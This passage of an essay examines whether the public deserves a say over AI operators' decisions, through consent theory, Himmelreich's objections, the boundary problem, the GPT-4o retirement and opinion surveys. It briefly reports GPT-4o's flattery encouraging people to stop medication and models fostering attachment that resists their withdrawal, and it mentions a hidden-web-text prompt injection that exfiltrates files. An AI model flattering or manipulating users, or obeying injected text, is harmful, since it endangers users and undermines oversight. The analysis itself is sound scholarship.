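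An operator might claim to have more consent than a state does, because its users sign up by choice, accept written terms and can close their accounts. Casual users do give more consent than most citizens ever give. But users who accept terms that allow later changes are agreeing to things nobody can yet describe, and people who never signed up have agreed to nothing. Leaving is also harder for someone who has built a business around a model, whose position is closer to that of Hume's artisan, too poor to leave his country, than to that of a customer choosing a magazine.

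A defender of the argument can drop the requirement that people have agreed and keep only the requirement that they can refuse. On this version, rule is legitimate only if the people under it, acting together, can stop or replace it. Hume's objection no longer applies, because the argument doesn't rely on a past agreement, and ordinary democracies roughly pass the test through their elections. But an individual who objects alone must live with the result, which differs from consent in the everyday sense. The revision also leaves open who has to act together when people all over the world use a system. And if legitimacy doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, the defender needs another reason why people should have the power to refuse.

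### Standing as equals

The public's claim to a say could rest on equality. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that developers who shape people's lives without listening to them fail to treat them as equals, even when the decisions turn out well. This argument is relational because it concerns how people stand towards one another. The paper criticises defending democratic governance by its results, since that defence would fail if experts working alone produced better AI systems.

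Part of their support is empirical. Research on courts and other authorities has found that people accept decisions more readily when they have a chance to be heard ("voice") and see a clear willingness to consider their needs ("benevolence"). In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think it fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that voice and benevolence matter, but admit that participants may simply have realised, after trying the alternatives, that the algorithm's division was the best available.

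Both readings concern perceived legitimacy. The experiment would be just as useful to an operator that wanted people to accept its decisions but didn't intend to change them. The philosophical part of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how people feel. It comes from *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) by the political theorist Iris Marion Young. In it, she argues that a just society lets people develop and express themselves and help determine the conditions of their own actions. People suffer domination, in her sense, when others can set those conditions for them and they have no such power in return. Pettit's account centres on an agent who could interfere at will, while Young's also covers bureaucracies and social structures with no particular master.

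Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to social media feeds and search engines, which many people can hardly avoid and which shape what they know and how they relate to each other. They conclude that the people affected, especially oppressed groups, need representation that decision-makers give due weight.

This gives the revised consent argument the foundation it lacked. People should be able to refuse an operator's decisions because a relationship in which one side sets all the terms is not a relationship between equals. This reasoning requires no contract, and it covers people who never use the system. Its weakness is that the threshold is unclear. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that Young leaves somewhat open how severe an influence on people's actions must be to count. A small change in a chatbot's tone surely falls below the threshold, and withdrawing a model that a disabled person relies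 on to communicate probably falls above it, but many updates fall in between.

### Five objections to wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that arguments of this kind do not justify involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he wants to make the administrative and executive parts of existing government more democratic instead of adding new layers of participation, so he is not defending rule by companies. Lin accordingly notes that Himmelreich attacks only one form of one idea of democratising AI. Himmelreich's objections are stronger against a plan for universal consultation than against a right to complain.

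His most basic objection is that AI creates no need for legitimation. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, he thinks the heavy burdens of participation can be justified where there is coercive power, pervasive impact or a cooperative system, and that AI adds none of these. In his view, courts and tax offices coerce people with or without algorithms, the deep effects that critics blame on AI come from the social structures around it, and AI neither creates nor extends cooperative systems. By this reasoning, a private chatbot would no more need public authorisation than a private magazine does.

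Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce, in a broad sense, because medicine, finance and the courts have built it in so deeply that people cannot opt out. This stretches the word, since a power company doesn't coerce people merely because they can't opt out of electricity. They argue more convincingly that developers' choices, such as what counts as a "fair" system, spread into society with the system, so the surrounding institutions aren't solely to blame for its impact. Wielinga and Buijsman add that social networks and search engines have their pervasive impact only because of their algorithms, and they read each of Himmelreich's three conditions as enough by itself to require democratic legitimation. ChatGPT fits this reply well because its flattery in April 2025 came from the model and reached people with no court or employer in between. So a private AI system can require democratic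 legitimation, though a product with a few thousand casual users would not.

Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. *Power to the People?* (2022), which recommends participation for many purposes, concedes that it is not the best way to settle matters that belong to democratic institutions and law. But legislation leaves much undecided. In an example from Wielinga and Buijsman, a law requires generative AI systems to watermark their output. A legislature that passes this law hasn't decided that employers may replace translators with AI as long as the output is watermarked. Lawmakers may also have neglected the groups with most at stake.

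The translators' case shows that a gap in the law can matter, but legislatures deliberately leave most private choices unregulated. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore limit their claim to choices with a dominating influence on people's lives. Even for those choices, a stronger regulator might fill the gap as well as a new participatory body would. The redundancy objection is weaker against a simple duty to listen, because existing law often lets the company decide whether to listen. Maas and Moreno Inglés, for example, cite a passage in the EU's AI Act under which providers should involve outsiders "when relevant" in choosing their risk measures.

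Himmelreich also argues that participation takes time, money and connections, which the most marginalised people have least of, so a process meant to help them can give everyone else more influence. Wielinga and Buijsman share this worry and add the danger of epistemic exploitation, in which an institution uses marginalised people's knowledge mainly for its own benefit. Borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, they liken this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings are accessible. They propose paying participants, recording what they say so that anyone can check whether it had an effect, and focusing more on governance, which gives people control, than on design, where they mostly provide labour.

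Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everyone, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes scaling the effort to the risk, noting that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares the democratic aim but prefers indirect oversight, because direct participation could be cumbersome and burden citizens. It also favours exploring ways for people to contest outcomes they disagree with. For decisions after release, combining indirect oversight with ways to contest outcomes seems to take the least of the public's time, since one person can object to a harmful change in a few minutes, while asking the public to approve every change would take far longer.

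The strongest objection is that participation is morally myopic, creating oversights and moral problems of its own. If OpenAI's test users had voted to keep the flattering GPT‑4o, for example, the decision would have harmed people whom it encouraged to stop taking their medication. Wielinga and Buijsman don't take up this objection, and Maas and Moreno Inglés also doubt that involving everyone is morally desirable. *The urban right to AI* suggests a division of labour that helps somewhat, in which residents set the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts work within them. But a public can misjudge an acceptable risk as easily as a technical setting, so people outside the process would still need protections that no vote could remove.

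Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. Lin mentions one such injustice, an algorithm widely used in American hospitals that systematically gave Black patients fewer medical resources. A majority might not notice or mind a fault like that. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a process that effectively represented oppressed groups would probably help, and that the main reason for democracy is the process itself. The first claim is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it and accept that better remedies may exist, so someone who only wants a fair hospital algorithm has more reason to demand an audit than a vote.

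Scepticism like Himmelreich's is disputed. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Himmelreich's case is persuasive against asking everyone about everything, but much less so against letting people object to a decision that has already changed what they receive, which takes little effort and doesn't require the public to foresee anything.

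### Being heard, getting an answer and deciding

A claim to "a say" could be a claim to any of the three levels of influence over a decision, and higher levels require more argument.

| Claim | What the operator must do | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A right to be heard | Provide a channel to the decision-makers and consider what arrives | The operator's decisions seriously affect people, who either know things it doesn't or deserve consideration as equals |
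| A right to an answer | Also explain what it decided and why, and let people challenge the explanation | People cannot easily escape the operator's discretion, so it owes them a justification |
| A right to decide | Accept the public's decision as final | The power resembles rule, some identifiable public may settle the matter for everyone, and existing institutions don't already do so adequately |

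The right to be heard is the easiest to defend because one can accept it without thinking that OpenAI rules anybody, just as one can expect a hospital to read complaints without thinking that it rules its patients. It is also the easiest to satisfy without changing anything. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of participation in the public sector, argues that participatory AI governance has become very good at documenting what communities say while preventing it from constraining the institution. An AI operator could likewise keep a thorough record of complaints without letting them affect its decisions.

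A right to an answer makes that harder. Maas and Moreno Inglés propose that developers disclose the input they received and show how they used it, that participants be able to contest this account, and that an independent party check the result. Their proposal concerns the design of AI systems, but the procedure would work at least as well for later changes. Since no company can explain every output of a model, Abiri suggests substitutes: stable published principles, short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to get a review. None of this depends on step 1 of the consent argument, since people who reject consent theory altogether can still agree that those with discretion over others owe them reasons.

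Some scholars argue for a stronger public right to decide. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) claim a "power right" for individuals and communities to shape AI's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks. They contrast this with narrower rights to have a decision explained or to contest it. Maas and Moreno Inglés likewise argue that participation achieves its intrinsic value only on the highest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, where citizens hold real power, and that this would require the option of refusing a system altogether.

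Even if every step of the continuing-consent argument is sound, it supports only a power to halt or reverse an operator's decision, which the public could exercise itself or through an independent body. Withdrawing consent is a way of stopping something. Locke's people may dismiss their rulers, but they don't draft the laws by doing so. Letting the public write the rules would need a further reason. Mushkani and colleagues offer several, including that society produces the data from which companies build their models. That is a fair reason to want something in return, but it could equally support a claim to payment, so it doesn't show that the public should have control.

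### A rollback, a political rule and a security fix

How much of a say people should have also depends on the decision. The case for hearing them is obvious in a rollback like that of April 2025, because OpenAI's own tests had missed the fault. OpenAI also explained itself, though nothing obliged it to. Dai and colleagues compare the episode with Reddit threads from around the same time that described severe mental health crises apparently connected with ChatGPT. Those complaints spread less widely and did not bring a comparable public explanation at the time. A right to an answer would have covered both groups, regardless of how widely their complaints spread.

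A right to decide is harder to defend here, because organising a vote among users would have taken longer than the rollback. A power to stop an update would be more useful. For example, an independent body investigating credible reports of serious harm could require the operator to restore the previous version in the meantime. This is a fairly modest power because the previous version is already familiar and the operator can reinstate the update later. But some people will have come to rely on the new version, and they would need to be heard too.

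Nearly every premise of the argument is at its strongest when an operator rewrites its rules on political content, so that its model describes parties, elections or immigration differently. The change affects the information people use to judge their governments, and the operator may have interests of its own, including good relations with those governments. Experts also can't settle what counts as even-handed. Since such a change is seldom urgent, the operator can publish the old and new texts, its reasons and any official requests behind the change before it takes effect, and it should, so that people get their answer while objecting can still make a difference.

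The danger of majority domination is greatest for political rules, even though they might seem the natural place for a public right to decide. A majority could vote to have the model misrepresent its opponents. An independent body with the power to suspend such a change would be safer than giving the public the final decision. The public could still help settle general principles, such as equal treatment of parties, that don't let a majority target a particular group.

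Continuing consent requires only that people be able to object to what their rulers are doing, not that they approve it beforehand, so it allows even an urgent security fix made without consultation. If hidden text on a web page can trick an AI agent into sending its user's private files to a stranger, the operator has to close the hole within hours, and announcing it first would help attackers, so nobody could sensibly demand a consultation. Locke allowed rulers a "prerogative" to act for the public good without the authority of law when events moved too fast for a legislature, and he left the people to judge afterwards whether rulers had used it well.

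An operator's emergency powers could work the same way. The operator would act at once, explain its decision when disclosure was safe, and then hear from people the fix had harmed, such as a blind user whose reading tool stopped working because the agent could no longer open attachments. The danger is that the operator might cite "security" to avoid discussing other changes. An outside reviewer with access to the confidential details could check that the threat was real, and an emergency restriction could lapse after a fixed period unless the operator justified keeping it.

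## Who counts as the public for a system used worldwide

If the public may object to an operator's decision, or even halt it, someone has to decide who belongs to the public. National elections rarely raise this question because the law already defines who can vote. No comparable rule exists for ChatGPT, which people use worldwide and which affects many who have never used it.

### Why a vote cannot choose its own voters

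A democratic vote cannot by itself settle who may take part, because somebody must first choose the voters for that vote. Choosing them democratically would require an earlier vote with the same problem, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, the name Frederick Whelan used in a 1983 paper. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius notes that very little had appeared on it before Whelan and the political scientist Robert Dahl took it up.

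Who counts as the public can decide the result of a vote. A poll on whether OpenAI should keep an old model might come out differently if it included only paying subscribers, all users, or users and their families. An operator that picks the voters keeps much of the power the vote was meant to share. Dai and colleagues propose a reporting scheme that has the same problem, because the organisation running it, which may be the operator, decides whose reports to accept. They suggest that the "affected population" could be a system's users alone, users and the people close to them, or a wider group that includes non-users affected by its use, such as the patients of a doctor who relies on it.

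### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

A vote can't settle who counts as the public, so theorists have looked for a principle that can. The best known is the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. A version appears in Justinian's sixth-century law code. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give people a claim to vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

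The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would, for most decisions, mean giving one to nearly everyone in the world. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are and which options they consider. Nobody can therefore list the affected people before the vote, and a list drawn up afterwards would come too late. The only electorate sure to include them all is everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. A vote on retiring a chatbot model, for example, could affect people who never used it if someone suggested giving the freed computing capacity to schools in Kenya or to an army. Goodin accepted this conclusion and proposed that people vote through representatives.

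Counting only serious or likely effects can avoid a worldwide electorate. But someone then has to decide how serious or likely an effect must be, and people just below that threshold will dispute the decision.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to the people a rule binds. It comes from Locke's and Rousseau's arguments about consent, and it covers more people than it first appears to. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so those foreigners should have a vote on such laws.

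Both principles were developed for governments, and they give different answers about who counts as the public when the decision-maker is a company. An operator's terms of use bind its customers, while its behaviour document shapes what everyone receives from the system but binds nobody outside the company.

| Group | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Have a say, with stakes from trivial to severe | Have a say, because the operator's terms bind them |
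| Relatives of users | Have a say if the system changes how the user behaves or copes | No say unless they hold accounts themselves |
| Workers whose jobs change | Have a say, often with a livelihood at stake | No say over the operator, since their employer's rules bind them |
| People an agent acts upon | Have a say, sometimes with their money or liberty at stake | No say in most cases, because they agreed to nothing |
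| People in countries with no power over the operator | Have a say wherever the effects reach them | Only the users among them have a say |

The all-subjected principle therefore favours customers, who can close their accounts, over a person whom an AI agent has wrongly reported to the police. This is a serious defect in a rule for deciding who has a say over AI. The defect matters less when the principle is applied to a state, because a state's laws bind most of the people it deeply affects.

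The wider principle is attractive because it would give a say to people in countries with no power over an operator. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana, where about $100 million helped to cut deaths from the disease while infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics blame the rise on the foundation's high salaries, which they say drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. Even if the critics are wrong, the people who may have been harmed had little influence over a well-meaning private body on another continent. The same could happen with AI. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that multinational companies and private standards bodies have prominent roles in making the rules, and think it far from certain that the affected public will have a say in them.

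The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, argues that the wider principle can destroy a group's ability to govern itself by giving influence to outsiders who don't share its values. A religious community that trained a model for its own members could lose control of it to people who merely disliked the results.

Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that having a say means having a vote. Fung and Gray list weaker kinds of influence, such as a chance to speak, or a duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect people. They also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire, in which serious harm to people who have no influence over a decision is a sign that something may be wrong and someone should investigate. On that reading, an operator needs to give strangers harmed by its agent a way to reach someone who must investigate.

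### Who had a stake in GPT‑4o

A company that retires a model on which some people depend emotionally has to deal with several of these groups at once. For example, in August 2025 OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT‑4o, then restored it within days after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. It retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

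The all-subjected principle is hard to apply to this case, because OpenAI doesn't order anyone to do anything when it withdraws a model. A strict reading therefore gives nobody a say, while a looser one includes every ChatGPT account holder, because they are all subject to terms that let OpenAI withdraw models. Under the looser reading, someone who talked to GPT‑4o every night would count as much as someone who had used ChatGPT twice to find a recipe, and the nightly user's husband or wife would not count at all.

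Under the all-affected principle, the public includes the nightly user, the spouse, and people who had built their work around GPT‑4o. It also includes users who might get faster service once OpenAI stopped running the model, and anyone its flattery might harm. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) shows some of what was at stake for those who protested. In 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025, about 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, with some posts doing both. One creative professional called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

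Those posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what kinds of loss people felt but not how many people felt them. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts over eight months is much larger, and shows that people also objected to how OpenAI had changed the model and managed its replacement. But every post carried the campaign's hashtag, so the collection leaves out users who were content to move on. Attachment may also vary by country. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found a high rate of it in Japanese posts, and a worldwide average could hide this.

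It is harder to say how much weight attachment deserves. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment a safety concern. If that is right, the protests partly result from a fault in the model. But people who would be devastated by the loss have a great deal at stake, whatever caused their attachment. They may also have the most to gain from ending it, even if they would prefer to keep the model. Their stake supports giving them time and help to adjust, but it doesn't settle whether the model should stay. Dismissing their views as symptoms would also be a mistake, close to the rung of Arnstein's ladder that she called therapy, where officials treat participants as patients to cure.

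Even if operators could measure stakes exactly and weighted votes accordingly, a majority with little at stake could still outvote the few people who bear all of the harm. Suppose 1,000 users vote on retiring a model. Retirement would benefit 990 of them by 1 unit each and harm the other ten by 50 units each. It wins by 990 to 10 with one vote each, and by 990 to 500 with weighted votes. The ten would win the weighted vote only if each of them stood to lose more than 99 units.

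In practice nobody can measure stakes this well. Goodin warns that people asked how much they have at stake will exaggerate to gain more votes. He prefers one vote each for a body that handles many matters, because people who care little about one issue will care more about another and the differences will roughly cancel out. He doubts that this works for a single-purpose body such as a water board, and a ballot about one company's model would be narrower still.

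Neither principle gives the ten users a protection they need, a claim that doesn't depend on outvoting anyone. When a model is retired, that would mean adequate notice, reasons, and serious consideration of alternatives. Alternatives often exist, because retirement almost never means deleting a model (Caswell, 2026, *Where do old AI models go when they die?*). Some models leave the public app but keep running elsewhere.

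As another alternative, one supporter of the Keep4o campaign asked OpenAI in October 2026 to publish the weights of retired models, without the training data or methods, so that the company would no longer have to run them (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). This would meet the campaigners' needs with little burden on other users. But OpenAI could never recall the weights, so people a flattering model might harm would also have a stake in the decision.

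Fung and Gray also discuss the "exclusive face" of the all-affected principle, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein's term for the idea that people whom a decision does not affect should have no influence over it. Someone who never used GPT‑4o and merely found its admirers ridiculous had no claim to help end their access, but someone whose brother stopped taking his medication on a chatbot's advice plainly does have a claim. The question of who has a claim will keep coming up. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT‑5.6, and the model's fans complained that the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

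### Counterpublics

Small groups face a difficulty even before a vote, because they may not yet have put their complaint into words that others understand. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in "Rethinking the Public Sphere" (1990) that when unequal groups debate in a single public arena, the dominant group's vocabulary and manners tend to prevail. Subordinated groups therefore form their own arenas, which she called counterpublics, where they work out their interests before taking their case to everyone else. Her main example was the American feminist movement, whose journals, bookshops and meetings spread terms such as "sexual harassment" for wrongs that the wider public had barely recognised.

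Deaf users of an AI system, or speakers of a minority language, could do something similar. By comparing their experiences, they might discover that a failure each had blamed on bad luck happened to all of them. A worldwide survey would probably miss it, because even a carefully drawn sample of 1,000 people will usually include nobody from a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population.

Keep4o resembles a counterpublic in some ways. Its members developed shared demands over many months and faced some contempt, including a post by an OpenAI employee who hoped that GPT‑4o would die soon. But Fraser was writing about socially subordinated groups, and disappointed customers don't become a subordinated group by organising. She also warned that some counterpublics are themselves undemocratic. Organising gives a group a claim to be heard, but its demands still have to be judged on their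 merits.

Dai and colleagues admit that they have a generic public in mind, and that whether their reporting scheme would help marginalised groups depends on its details. One detail is whether the analysts look for patterns within small groups. Members of these groups may also report at different rates from everyone else.

### What a majority may decide about someone else's assistant

Minorities also need protection from majorities that understand them and disapprove. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values share control without imposing one way of life, from homogenising democracy, which finds the majority's values and makes everybody live by them. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim and votes on everything anyone builds there, so the Muslims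 probably can't get a mosque approved.

By the same reasoning, a majority should not decide what a consenting adult's assistant may say to that adult. Masley adds that many who want more democratic chatbots would dislike the result. Polls show more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and Masley expects a model built to match the median American would express uncertainty about evolution. He also quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an outside ethics board that Google set up. The board had nine members and no legal power to block anything, and it collapsed within a week of protests against one conservative member.

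Masley's objection is persuasive against putting a model's opinions to a vote, but less so as a defence of the present arrangement, in which a company chooses them. He says he is happy to see many of his own values reflected in current models, and people who don't share those values have less reason to be content. He would prefer that communities with different outlooks each have powerful models of their own. This remedy doesn't depend on whose values current models reflect, but few communities have the resources for it.

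His objection also covers only part of what an operator decides. Masley himself accepts democratic control over dangerous weapons and concentrated power, and Goodin draws a similar line for governments. Goodin would keep majorities out of a private sphere, leave local matters to local bodies, and reserve for the widest body only what concerns everyone. Applied to an AI system, this would divide its settings roughly as follows:

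- **Set by each user:** tone, political humour, frank medical information, or fiction that others would find offensive, at least for adults.
- **Set by region:** matters on which legitimate laws differ, such as what a model may publish about a criminal trial.
- **Common to all:** protections for people outside the conversation, such as rules against helping a user to stalk someone or letting an agent defraud a stranger.

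A user can waive a protection that exists for his own benefit, but not one that exists for his neighbour's. Settings that protect other people therefore have to be common to all users, and the people they protect, many of them non-users, have the best claim to influence them.

Regional settings are the most dangerous of the three because they can give a local majority or government power over a minority. If a state demanded that every chatbot condemn homosexuality, calling this a regional preference would not protect gay users there. Individual rights would therefore have to limit regional settings as well.

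It is hard to say whether the public or each individual should make decisions about emotional dependence on AI. Ovadya and colleagues list limits on relationships between people and AI among the decisions that a democratic process might plausibly make, because such relationships could change a society's norms. Under Masley's argument, adults would choose their own companions. A reasonable compromise might be to set common rules for how companies design companions, such as a ban on encouraging users to cut off their friends, and let each adult decide whether to use one. This compromise would not oblige OpenAI to keep running a particular model.

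### Why general-purpose models are harder, and the layered answer

The public for a system with one purpose is often fairly easy to identify. If a city uses an algorithm to allocate school places, the parents, pupils and teachers are known, and they can discuss actual cases. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) explains why this doesn't work for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build many different products. Such a model has no fixed set of uses, so nobody can say in advance who its stakeholders are, and its developer answers to no particular community.

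The questions also become vaguer. Suresh and colleagues compare asking a teacher whether a model should put "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions" with asking her about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom. She is an expert on her classroom but has little basis for answering the abstract question.

Suresh and colleagues reviewed the main ways developers had sought outside input, including paying people to rate answers, inviting the public to help write rules, and recruiting experts to look for faults. Most of these only consulted people, with no guarantee that their contribution would change the model. The researchers call this limit the "participatory ceiling". They blame it partly on companies' lack of incentive to share control and partly on the attempt to make one model suit every context, so public ownership alone would not remove it.

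Their answer is to move most participation away from the general model. They borrow their terms from carpentry:

- The **foundation** is the general model itself.
- The **subfloor** serves one field, such as health care or journalism, with shared data, audits and rules. Non-profit groups, unions or local governments would usually own it.
- The **surface** is a particular tool in a particular place.

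In their example from medicine, hospitals want software that transcribes doctor-patient conversations. A general developer is unlikely to know every dialect or every way a transcript could mislead a doctor, and a single clinic has too little data to check for these problems. At the subfloor, patients' organisations from several communities would pool recordings, improve a shared speech model and audit it for the risks each community had identified. At the surface, the patients and staff of one clinic would decide whether they wanted the tool at all.

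A subfloor could also help people in a field put pressure on the developers of foundation models. Suresh and colleagues imagine a journalists' union bargaining with AI developers over the use of its members' articles, which a single writer could hardly do alone.

The three cases they work through are hypothetical, and they admit several weaknesses. It could be unclear which layer is responsible for harm, a subfloor with a very broad remit could become another central power, and participation still takes people's time. They also ask how to set the boundaries between subfloors, which is the boundary problem again on a smaller scale. Systems already in use have a further weakness, because the operator can still change the foundation overnight, and a hospital group's audit may then no longer hold. A subfloor would need advance notice of such changes, and perhaps a right to stay on the old version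 while it repeated its tests.

Later work has filled in parts of the scheme. *Participatory AI* (2025) criticizes Suresh and colleagues for not setting out a full design process, and mentions a project in which journalists helped design a language model under their own control. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) addresses the technical side. It gathered 61 language models from separate contributors and combined up to 32 of them in one system, while keeping each contribution identifiable. This could in principle let a community maintain its own part of a larger system. So far, though, the contributors have been academics and the system has been tested on benchmarks. People who can supply a language model are also seldom those with the least power.

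*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) distinguishes how creative communities store their data, how the data circulates, and how models learn from it. It argues that communities have mostly governed storage and circulation while neglecting learning. An artists' collective may let a company train on its work and still have no influence over what the company later does with the model.

Public participation after release remains fairly uncommon. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found that 85 documented public involvement in defining the problem, but only 33 documented it in deployment. Only three had formal governance shared between a community and an institution.

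The layered approach suits hospitals and newsrooms best, because they already have patients' groups and unions that know their members. It offers less to people who use a general chatbot for companionship. These users share no profession and often don't want to identify themselves, so they still have to deal with the operator directly unless a charity or users' association represents them.

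## Asking the public through surveys and citizens' assemblies

People who have no union or patients' group behind them can still influence an operator if it asks for their views. Operators usually ask through a survey, which collects raw opinion, meaning what people say without preparation, often about something they have had no reason to think through. A citizens' assembly aims at considered judgement. Organisers choose its members by lot to mirror a population, and the members hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Neither method produces a binding decision unless a law or a firm promise gives the result effect.

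Whether the public deliberates carefully and whether its decision is binding are separate questions. Many referendums turn opinion into law without careful deliberation, and many governments have shelved an assembly's careful report. Facebook, now Meta, let its users vote on some platform policies and promised to honour the result if 30 per cent of them took part. The experiment failed because turnout was low, according to Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*.

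### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023 and has hardly moved since, although AI systems have changed a great deal. The answers therefore probably reflect a general attitude more than a reaction to any particular system.

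Answers also depend on whom pollsters ask and how. In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A few weeks earlier, only half of 1,502 registered voters had said much the same in another poll (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

Survey results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, six in ten Republicans chose independence, and independents split evenly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) included a neutral option when it asked 1,330 citizens about building new data centres in their area, and 30 per cent chose it, while 49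 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent were in favour. Many of Fox's respondents might also have chosen a neutral answer if they had been offered one.

Large majorities usually support specific AI rules when surveys ask about them. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* that half of voters in its undated poll would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, another 20 per cent would let them do so indefinitely, and 16 per cent would bar them from regulating it. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults, more than 73 per cent wanted a legal right to deal with a human being in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026).

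Survey questions about AI rules seldom include the rules' possible drawbacks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) rests partly on a question put to 1,690 adults in June, about requiring AI companies "to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their most powerful systems. The question left out possible drawbacks, such as giving attackers useful information, so support for the rule can't show how people would choose if they had to accept those drawbacks.

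Gold's poll found that voters in both parties wanted the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. If the question used those words, it was leading. The poll's sponsor, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, also had an interest in the result, because the AI industry had opposed Bores when he ran for Congress. But the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. People may well want the public to be in charge without wanting to spend their own time on it, which is a reason to prefer arrangements that require a lot from a few people or very little from everyone.

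Polls like these are of limited use to an operator deciding what to do about a released system. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, thinks that polling gives only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals. The questions above concern laws, the speed of development and the use of AI in general, and none is about updating or retiring a model. Many respondents would know little about the model if they were asked such a question. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 per cent of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51 per cent had heard of Claude.

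Some pollsters try to improve on ordinary polls by informing people first. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland typically briefs respondents on a proposal and shows them arguments on both sides before asking their opinion. It surveyed 2,509 Americans about AI in February and 600 people in Ohio in May and June, drawing both samples from commercial online panels and weighting them to match the census. Respondents to such surveys are better informed than those in an ordinary poll, but they still answer alone and can't question an expert or hear from someone with different experience.

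### How OpenAI surveyed people about its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey about the company's own models. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts rather than the Model Spec itself. The prompts were invented examples of what a user might ask, and OpenAI picked them because people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible replies and explained their choice. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data, includes some of the prompts. One asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In another, a manager who thought women too emotional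 to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants also rated features that a reply might have, from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something they strongly wanted), and could add their own.

To determine which replies best fit the Model Spec, OpenAI then gave the document to one of its models, GPT‑5 Thinking, and had it rank the same replies. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed with it most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

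This figure is less impressive than it looks, because a random ranking would score 50 per cent if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as Hitzig and colleagues do in their later work. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec itself.

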